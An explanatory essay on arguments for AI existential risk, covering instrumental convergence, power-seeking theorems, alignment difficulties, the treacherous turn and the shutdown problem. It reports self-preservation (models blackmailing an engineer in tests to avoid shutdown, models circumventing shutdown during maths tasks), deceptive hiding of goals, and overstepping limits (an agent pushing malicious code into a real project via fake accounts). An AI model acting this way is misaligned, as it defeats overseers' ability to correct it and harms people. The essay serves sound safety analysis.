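- Self-improvement. Better reasoning and information usually lead to better decisions, though not always by enough to cover their cost. A sea squirt larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and digests part of its own brain.
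- Better technology. The agent gets more of what it wants from the same materials.
- Resources. Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal. Even an AI that cared only about what happened on one planet could use the rest of the galaxy to defend that planet and to plan for it.

*Instrumental Convergence*, an If Anyone Builds It web page by defenders of the thesis, compares these aims to refuelling, which almost all drivers have to do whatever their destination.

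### From useful to unlimited

Bostrom's thesis combines a claim about what would help an agent with a claim about what the agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the two and adds a third claim that the case for existential risk needs. The weakest claim is that power is useful for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek power. The strongest is that they would seek so much that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

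Thorstad illustrates the gaps with money, which would help with many of his goals and which he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek power over the whole world, and most would find the idea unappealing.

An agent might also decline to pursue power that would be useful to have, because it would have to give up too much to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says that having a billion dollars might well help him, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, similarly argues that the instrumental convergence thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. A fortune that takes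 twenty years to earn raises your chances of writing a great novel compared with poverty, but perhaps not compared with spending those years writing.

The usual answer is that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so saying there are few already assumes something about its desires. This is true of drawbacks in general, but spending time and energy and risking failure are drawbacks for most goals, and a more capable agent would need less time and energy and be less likely to fail.

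### A theorem about random goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a mathematical form. In its model, the world has a finite number of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action, moves to another state and receives a reward that depends on where it is. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal agent acts to maximize its total reward, perhaps giving later rewards less weight.

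Suppose an agent can either stop at an end state, where it remains forever, or go on to a junction from which it can reach any of three other end states. It cares only about the long run, so the reward at the junction doesn't matter. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 9, 4, 2 and 1 to the four end states. In 18 of them the 9 lies beyond the junction, so going on is best. Stopping is best in the other six. The same holds for any four different rewards, so if we draw a goal at random without favouring any state, going on is best three times in four.

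Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the stopping state has a power of ½, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of ¾, because the agent can pick the best of three draws.

The general theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of a smaller set with the states relabelled. At least as many ways of shuffling the rewards then favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown is usually a single end state, so most goals favour avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

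The three-in-four figure depends on several assumptions, and the same example shows what happens when they fail.

| Change to the example | Chance that the agent goes on |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| The agent cares only about its next reward | 50% |
| Each reward counts half as much as the one before | 62.5% |
| The agent picks the better option only 80% of the time | 65% |
| Its designers make stopping the best outcome in 70% of cases | 30% |
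| The stopping state becomes six separate end states | 33% |

The second and third rows assume that rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the chance is ½ + γ/4. The tendency to go on therefore grows with patience and disappears in a completely short-sighted agent (γ = 0).

The agent in the theorem also sees the whole state of its world and always finds the best plan, and real systems do neither. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the result to nearly optimal agents, and Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. However, they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power, and they only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe a small environment in which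 reaching the more powerful position requires a detour, so most goals favour skipping it.

The last row of the table is a small version of an objection from Thorstad. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Developers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. If a sensible agent would instead treat Dreamland's states as one because they are so alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown depends on that number.

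This is a good reason not to treat 75% as a forecast, but it weakens Omohundro's argument much less. The chess robot avoids shutdown because it can't play chess once it is shut down, and it can't play chess in Dreamland either, regardless of how many sheep are there.

### Whether random goals favour power at all

Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if we knew nothing about her desires. He proves that if her desires are drawn at random, then in a single choice between two acts she is equally likely to prefer either. For example, there is a 50% chance that she would prefer seizing a power station to leaving it alone.

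Gallow does find three biases once there are more options or a series of choices:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one illustration with three acts, she chooses the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%.
- She is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases.
- She tends to prefer acts that allow her more choices later. If someone offers a different prize each day and the game ends when she takes one, she will probably wait on the first day, since one of the later prizes is probably better.

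None of these biases is quite a bias toward power. A preference for more choices can conflict with survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she lives. Other things being equal, she will probably play, because only playing can lead to further choices. Gallow also stresses that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

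The bias toward keeping one's desires is the best support Gallow finds for any item on Bostrom's list, but even that item is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that being rational about means and ends doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow's 50% result depends heavily on what he means by random desires. He draws Sia's liking for each possible world independently, even when two worlds differ only in whether she calculates the same number of digits of pi on a stolen supercomputer or on her own. She is therefore as likely to object to the extra computer as to welcome it. Most goals that people would recognise as goals don't vary in this way. An AI that wanted a cure for malaria would presumably value the cure about equally whichever laboratory it came from, so a second laboratory would help. Random desires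 are the right model of complete ignorance, but they leave out the connection between means and ends that makes resources useful.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly vindicates the thesis without the assumptions about rewards that Turner and colleagues make. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything a second position does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position would also let it pursue any goal more successfully, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there.

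Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can choose to remain inactive, as a destroyed agent must, and usually has other options. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it. Money and computing power fit less well, because the claim that they help with every goal requires some idealisation.

Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely look like this. In most of them, each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Often neither option gives more power in any sense that would help us predict what the agent will do. He argues that the thesis becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. That makes sense, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about whatever it wants most. The theory is therefore more useful for the situation that people worry about than for the everyday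 decisions of present systems.

### Modest and short-term goals

Some goals give an agent little reason to seek power, even if it pursues them perfectly. Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or taking over the dairy industry would make you wait longer.

Bostrom argues that an AI may keep seeking resources even if its goal has a natural stopping point. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that each one meets the specification. It could check again, then build better instruments and check once more. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if nothing else is worth doing, the AI has a reason to keep checking and to keep acquiring resources to do so.

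This reply holds only if checking has no downside for the AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a mistake, and each check cuts that chance by 90%. The first check reduces the risk by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the AI dislikes making a check as much as a 0.01-point increase in risk, it stops after two. Even a slight preference for avoiding effort is therefore enough to prevent the takeover.

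Modest goals are therefore an exception to instrumental convergence that developers could use. But much of the value of a very capable AI lies in long, ambitious work, such as running a business or developing a drug. A company that sold only milk-fetching agents would lose customers to one whose agents could manage the whole supply chain. An AI given a modest task may also have a larger goal. If training had taught it to make its deliveries as reliable as possible over many years, fetching today's quart of milk would be only one step toward that goal.

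### What training selects for

Developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think this may be hard. Thorstad gives the example of an old lady crossing the road, whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder. Most ways of shuffling the values he places on those four acts would make him a criminal, but it is not mere luck that he isn't one. Adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous. He argues that a superintelligence with even imperfect training and moral learning could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

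So counting the possible bad goals, or the possible minds, does not show how likely training is to produce a bad one. Training is selective, but the risk depends on what it selects for, and developers have strong reasons to select agents that persist and succeed over long tasks. Tarsney expects people to choose increasingly agentic systems because a system that carries out complex plans can replace human labour.

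An agent trained to keep a company's servers running for a year will tend to score better if it makes backups of itself, holds on to its passwords, reserves spare computing power and finds ways around obstacles. Training rewards these habits even if no developer thought of them, and each is a small example of something on Bostrom's list. This argument requires only that tasks be easier to complete with more control, whereas the theorem requires random goals.

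Developers can also train for restraint by penalizing an agent for exceeding its budget or using a password it was not given, and rewarding it for stopping when asked. The selection argument is therefore a good reason to expect some power-seeking from useful agents, but we can't infer from it how much will remain after training against it. Tests in which someone tries to shut a model down provide some evidence on that question.

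### Whether AI systems maximise anything

Tarsney's proofs assume that an agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Thorstad observes that it may not be obvious that AI systems choose this way. A language model may behave cautiously in one conversation and recklessly in the next.

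One argument that capable systems will nevertheless become maximisers is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose money. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. A trader could repeat the same three swaps forever, collecting three cents each round. Training that penalises losses should remove the inconsistency. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments, and Bostrom notes that an agent may lose little by being inconsistent if it never expects to meet such a trader or refuses to bet.

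A language model might seek power even if it doesn't maximise anything. People don't maximise expected utility, but they still save money, change jobs for more authority and resist being locked up. To seek power, an AI needs only to keep steering toward some outcome. Tarsney thinks that language models are not particularly agentic on their own but can behave agentically once developers build them into larger systems. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the stronger view that today's models already have beliefs, desires and intentions.

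The lack of a single goal matters more to the claim about takeover. A system that pursues one objective today and another tomorrow has less reason to plan for the next decade. It would also be harder to predict and might seek power in some contexts but not others.

### How much power an AI would want

An AI might want power and still leave humanity in charge. Cappelen and colleagues compare AIs to countries. A country can seek power without wanting to destroy all other countries, partly because it may care at least a little about the people who live there. An AI that cared somewhat about human welfare might also stop well short of catastrophe.

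Thorstad thinks many arguments skip over this question by treating any misalignment as dangerous. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, an AI must either give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity or have another goal that can grow valuable enough to outweigh that harm. He calls these possibilities "catastrophic underweighting" and "rapid swamping".

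Swamping can happen even to an AI that cares quite a lot about people. Suppose it gives human control of the future a value of 1,000 and each factory it builds a value of 1. It leaves people in charge if taking over would let it build 500 more factories, but takes over if it could build a million more, even though its values are the same in both cases. If the total value of its factories could never exceed 900, it would leave people in charge no matter how many it could build. An AI that firmly refused to disempower people, whatever the gain, would do the same.

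As evidence that AI would have such restraint, Thorstad reports a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already "far from the best" when he used it. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that language models do not interpret instructions as absurdly literally as the AIs in early thought experiments. It is weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do when it could gain from breaking the rule, because such an agent, like the hospital's AI, might explain the rule correctly and still break it.

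Only the weakest of the three claims is well supported in general, namely that power is useful for most goals that concern the world beyond the next few minutes. Capable agents are likely to seek some power if developers keep training them for long, open-ended work, and much less likely to if developers give them modest tasks and reward restraint. Neither Turner's theorem nor the list of intermediate aims establishes the strongest claim, that AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Most people would refuse to rob the bank because of the other things they care about, so the strongest claim depends on whether developers can make an AI care about such things too, enough that no gain would outweigh them.

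## Why it is hard to give an AI the goals we intend

Developers who want an AI to care about people have to express what they want in a form that training can use, a problem researchers call outer alignment. They also have to make the trained system adopt it as a goal, which researchers call inner alignment. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, compares outer alignment to being careful what you wish for, and inner alignment to summoning a demon that may not grant your wish at all.

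### Stating what we want

The simplest failures come from taking a request literally. If a manager asks an AI to reduce customer complaints to zero, it could disconnect the phone line, which would meet the request but isn't what the manager wants. Today's language models rarely make such crude mistakes, because they have learned from human text what people usually mean.

Scores are a harder problem than wording. Any score that developers use in training is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Human evaluators, for example, sometimes prefer a stylish or flattering answer to a better one, so a model trained on their scores learns style and flattery too. MIRI expects this kind of training to fail completely once AI proposes plans that the evaluators aren't clever enough to understand.

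A proxy for a goal can work well until an AI searches extensively for ways to score highly on it. Suppose evaluators judge plans accurately, except that one plan in a thousand is harmful but looks good enough to outscore every honest plan. An AI that considers ten plans and picks the highest-scoring one will choose a harmful plan about 1% of the time. If it considers a thousand plans, the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is over 99.99%. The evaluators are equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger search is more likely to include a plan they misjudge. If such plans exist, a more capable AI therefore needs more accurate scores.

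People also want many things at once. Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are complex, meaning that no short formula captures them, and fragile, meaning that leaving out one part can spoil the whole. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) recounts an example from a 2009 post by Yudkowsky, in which an AI that shares every human value except the dislike of boredom might create a future that repeats one otherwise perfect moment over and over. Complexity alone would be less alarming, because an AI with 95% of our values might still build a future 95% as good as the best one, but if values are also fragile, that future could be worth almost nothing.

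### Why several goals fit the same training

Even a perfect score would not solve the second problem, because reinforcement learning rewards what a model produces, not its reasons for producing it. Suppose a model prepares a company's accounts and a grader scores them. Accurate accounts get the same score whether the model aims at accuracy or at the grader's approval. A grader that also reads the model's written reasoning has more text to score, but it still can't score the goal itself. At least three goals would produce the same behaviour as long as the grader is always right and can always order more training.

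| The model's goal | When the grader is right | When the grader would miss an error | When nobody can retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate accounts | Accurate accounts | Accurate accounts | Accurate accounts |
| The grader's approval | Accurate accounts | Whatever passes | Whatever passes |
| Something else, which retraining would threaten | Accurate accounts | Whatever passes | Pursues the other goal |

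Training works against a goal only if that goal lowers the model's score in some training case. Developers can separate the first two goals by planting errors that a grader would usually miss and then checking for them. The third goal is much harder to rule out, because nobody can safely create a real situation in which people can no longer retrain the model.

Grading mistakes make this worse. If a grader sometimes marks accurate accounts as wrong, a model that aims at approval will outscore one that aims at accuracy, and training will favour the wrong goal. *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists accurate evaluation as one of the main difficulties, along with limited data, AI systems that work against their overseers, and the opacity of AI thinking.

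When several goals are consistent with a model's alignment training, what it learned earlier can affect which one it adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and alignment training that trained models on synthetic documents about a "Model Spec", a description of how they should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description the documents discussed. Alignment training alone therefore does not determine a model's values, though developers can influence them through earlier training.

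Goal misgeneralisation happens when an AI remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed in roughly this way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) explains that nearly all the training meant to make these models harmless consisted of conversations with a user, which had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. But when the models acted as agents in fictional test scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

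Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some other part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Where that training gave no clear guidance, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about badly behaved AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The models may therefore have learned good conduct for one character in one kind of situation, rather than a single wrong goal pursued everywhere.

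*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is easy to recognise, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is much harder. Training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour carries over to running the world is closer to the harder case.

### MIRI's argument that the goals will be wrong

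MIRI thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods is very likely to have the wrong goals. It points out that developers "grow" modern AI rather than design it, and do not understand how the resulting network works. They have no way to give the network a particular goal or to check that it has that goal.

The next step in the argument is that training tends to find simple solutions that work well enough and then build on them. The resulting goals are likely to be proxies that matched the intended goal during training but diverge from it as the AI becomes more capable. MIRI's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, but people evolved a taste for sweet and fatty food, among other things, rather than the goal of spreading their genes. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people became clever enough to invent junk food.

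MIRI also compares training an AI to training a tiger not to eat you. The tiger learns to connect certain actions with certain results, but it doesn't come to want you to stay alive. If it gets hungry enough, the training may fail.

On this view, inner alignment is the more fundamental problem. The paperclip maximiser has the goal that somebody gave it, but MIRI thinks developers are not close to being able to give a superintelligence any goal they choose, even a bad one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, discusses the "alien drives" that he and Yudkowsky expect training to produce.

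The fact that developers grow AI does not by itself show that its goals will be badly wrong. Gardeners don't design tomato plants, yet they can rely on getting tomatoes because people have grown them many times before, but nobody has grown a superintelligence. The evolution example shows that a selection process can produce goals quite unlike its target, but it is only one case, and our ancestors did not have millions of examples of good behaviour or an explanation of what natural selection favoured. MIRI accepts that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but argues that the two are alike in the way that matters.

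### Experiments on training better goals

Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways to fix the failure in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training set sizes are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

| Additional training | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour |
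|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the second row, the model was trained on about ten thousand examples of an AI resisting almost the same temptations as in the tests, yet it misbehaved only about a third less often. Examples in which the AI discussed its values and obligations reduced misbehavior much more.

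The advice training had little in common with the tests. In each example, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the AI what to do. The AI gave advice but took no action itself. Claude wrote these answers, then rewrote them to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the subject.

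Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, and the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on imitation tests, showed the same pattern. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Training on a test can therefore stop the misbehaviour that developers measure without removing its cause.

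In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The gains from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against the idea that training can change an AI's behaviour only in situations like those it trained on. But the obvious method worked badly, and the researchers found better ones by trial and error, without fully understanding why they worked. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5. The tests, like the training, measure only behaviour, so they can't rule out the third goal in the accounting example.

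Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is his overall judgement rather than the result of one experiment, but he has access to Anthropic's models. It is compatible with the earlier results, since some methods can generalise well even if most do not.

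Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, offer some counter-evidence. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But public benchmarks already measured all ten failures, and researchers cannot use this approach on a bad goal that no one has thought to test for.

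### Whether small errors would be catastrophic

The AI researcher Katja Grace accepts that an AI's goals will not match ours exactly, but doubts that they need to. People already differ in their values, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Grace therefore pictures human values as a region rather than a point. If an AI's values fall within that region, a future shaped by the AI would not have to be worse, on average, than one shaped by some other person. Anyone arguing that AI would be catastrophic then has to show how far its values would be from ours and how large a difference would lead to catastrophe.

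Grace also questions whether Yudkowsky's boredom example shows that values are fragile, because it removes one component entirely rather than getting every component slightly wrong. A face without a nose looks terrible, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, a person trying to write down human values might forget boredom, but writing them down seemed closer to the plan in 2009 than it does now. If an AI learned our values as well as image generators have learned faces, it might act on them better than we do.

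Soares replied on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". An image generator produces typical faces. An AI that optimises for something looks for the most extreme example, and the image a network rates as most facelike might not look like a face to us. The harmful plan in a thousand is the same problem. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of a good future might judge ordinary futures well but choose a horrible one when it searches through all of them.

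Whether this answers Grace depends on how an AI would use its values. People usually use their idea of a perfect friend to judge the people they meet, rather than to search for whoever would trigger it most strongly. An AI that chose plans this way might never come across the horrible extremes, though one that searched very widely for the highest-scoring plan probably would.

Faces are also unusually easy for an AI to learn, because people can spot an unrealistic one at a glance. We are much worse at recognising a bad future, so the examples we give an AI may contain mistakes. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that AI values could differ from human ones by more than people commonly acknowledge.

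Grace makes a good case against the view that any error is fatal, but it depends on the AI really having learned something close to our values. Grace accepts that an AI which only pretended to share them, so that people would give it more freedom, could have almost any goal. We could then infer very little from its good behaviour about how close its values were to ours.

### Whether today's models already have good goals

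Today's models understand quite well what people want, and mostly do it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average person would want, he would probably choose Claude, though he thinks it would be close. He is still very worried about future models.

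MIRI answers that an AI can give the right answers on an ethics test without having human values, as the hospital's AI did. It adds that developers have to work hard to make their models look obedient, and gives the example of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot whose strange behaviour showed the public what the model was like beneath its obedient appearance. But if Sydney is evidence that alignment is hard, by the same reasoning the many later chatbots that behave much better suggest it is easier than people feared.

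How reassuring current models are also depends on how developers train later ones. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many of the reasons for optimism about language models have come to apply less over time. Reinforcement learning can reward any method that gets results, including methods no decent person would use. The essay still presents the problem as less intractable than Yudkowsky does.

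In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Steven Byrnes (2026) contrasts the views of Yudkowsky and Soares with those of researchers who reason mainly from language models. Byrnes has some sympathy with both camps, but thinks there are good reasons to expect a superintelligence to be ruthless and deceptive unless there is a breakthrough in alignment.

The two camps predict different behaviour from the next few generations of models. If today's good behaviour reflects good goals, it should survive more reinforcement learning and extend to situations that training didn't cover. If it is mostly superficial, models should behave worse in unfamiliar situations as they become more capable. Good behaviour would be harder to interpret than bad behaviour, because a capable AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well for as long as people could still retrain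 it.

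## Whether people could notice and correct a dangerous AI

Misalignment need not be fatal if people can notice and correct it. Anthropic's researchers caught Claude 4 models blackmailing a fictional engineer and found training that removed most of the behaviour, and nobody was hurt. Aircraft became safe through a long series of similar repairs. People who argue that AI poses an existential risk therefore have to explain why this process might fail for AI. They say that a dangerous AI may behave well until people can no longer stop it, that people may not survive the first serious failure, and that developers in a race may continue despite a warning.

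### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that an AI with bad goals has good reason to behave well while people can still retrain it or switch it off, because cooperating then serves its goals better than rebelling. Once it is strong enough to resist them, that reason disappears. Bostrom called the resulting change in behaviour the treacherous turn. If he is right, good behaviour by a weak AI is little evidence that it will behave well when it is strong.

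Passing tests is weaker evidence that an AI has good goals if an AI with bad goals would rarely fail them. Suppose developers think an AI is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and it passes 50 tests. If a bad AI would fail one test in ten, it would pass all 50 only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰), so the developers can be more than 99% confident that this one is good. But if a bad AI would fail only one test in a thousand, because it nearly always recognises a test, it would pass all 50 about 95% of the time, and the developers' confidence should rise only from 50% to 51%.

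Bostrom imagined years in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, and people reasonably conclude that intelligence makes AI safer. The trend then reverses when an AI becomes smart enough to benefit from deceiving people. This reversal could also happen without deception. An AI whose goal is to please its owner might do excellent work for years, then discover that it could produce more pleasure by altering the owner's brain. Its behavior would change because good work was no longer the best way to achieve the same goal.

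One objection is that before AI systems can deceive people skilfully, some should be capable enough to see a reason for hiding their goals but still do it badly. Catching such a system would warn its developers. They might waste that warning, though, if they simply trained the model until they stopped catching it, since this could remove the clumsy deception and leave the skilful kind.

### Only one attempt

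*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) notes that if superintelligent AI does pose an existential risk, humanity "likely gets only one chance to get the response right". Engineers usually learn from failure. When a rocket explodes, they study the wreckage and build a better one. But if an AI takes over the world, nobody will be able to fix its design.

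People can still practise on weaker systems, and the lessons will carry over if strong systems fail in similar ways. But a weak AI never has a real opportunity to take over, so people can't observe what it would do with one.

The argument also assumes that no AI attempts a takeover too early. Suppose successive generations of a misaligned AI would have a 2%, 10%, 50% and 95% chance of succeeding. If the first generation tried, it would almost certainly fail, and people would learn a great deal from the attempt. Waiting for the 95% chance makes sense for an AI that expects its successors to share its goals, but one that expects developers to replace it soon with an AI with quite different goals might try despite the 2% chance.

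### Racing between developers

Even a clear warning helps only if someone acts on it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the development of more powerful AI for six months, and none did. Swoboda and colleagues infer that developers are unlikely to act responsibly when far more money is at stake. But few people in 2023 thought the next models were dangerous, so the refusal is weaker evidence of how developers would respond to an obvious danger.

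The more worrying case is a danger that is real but disputed. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's model has a 4% chance. It may decide to release first, reasoning that the world is better off with the safer model in the lead. If the rival releases its model anyway, the total risk is nearly 6%. Each company might prefer that neither release a model, but doesn't want to be the only one to stop.

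Voluntary checks are easy to skip under such pressure. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first sending it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. That doesn't show that competition was the reason. Anthropic has also published embarrassing reports about its own models, which a company that cared only about the race would probably have withheld.

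### The shutdown problem

Even if people notice a dangerous AI and agree to stop it, the AI might resist. The shutdown problem is to design an AI that shuts down when asked, doesn't try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The third condition makes the problem hard, because a system that does nothing would meet the first two.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual reasons for thinking the problem is hard need much more support. He considers the version that matters for existential risk, in which people ask an AI to stop actions that would lead to an existential catastrophe.

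Instrumental convergence gives one reason an AI might resist being shut down, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, may favour shutting down. An existential catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. So this argument, like the claim that an AI would disempower humanity, works only if the AI cares too little about people.

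The other reason is empirical. Thorstad examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction". In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once researchers explained how to comply.

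As Thorstad says, the experiment used only one task, nobody would have been harmed, and most of the trouble came from one model. The models may have treated finishing the problems as what people wanted. So the experiment is poor evidence of how an AI would behave if it were causing a catastrophe and knew that people wanted it to stop.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will stop anyone from pressing its off switch whenever it prefers what happens if it stays on. One condition is that the agent has no objection to the act of tampering with the switch. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A request can change what an agent prefers and also give it information. If people urgently ask an AI to stop, it should suspect that carrying on would end badly.

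This reply works for an AI that shares enough of our values to agree about what "badly" means. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the same request only that people were about to interfere with its paperclips. Thorstad answers that defenders of the argument would have to show that AI will be this indifferent to people. He is right, but the earlier premises about goals and power are meant to establish that. Shutdown is probably hard if those premises are true, but otherwise the shutdown problem gives little independent reason to worry.

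Solving the problem can also make an AI perform worse. Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter life, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In a simple game where the short version offers one coin and the long version offers a hundred, a neutral agent chooses each version half the time and averages about 50 coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting without better evidence of the danger. Even with better evidence, a developer in a close race would be tempted to avoid it.

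### The AISI test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 AISI tested several models' hacking ability by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers deliberately allowed access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Claude Mythos 5, which was tested in 43 runs.

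In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it.

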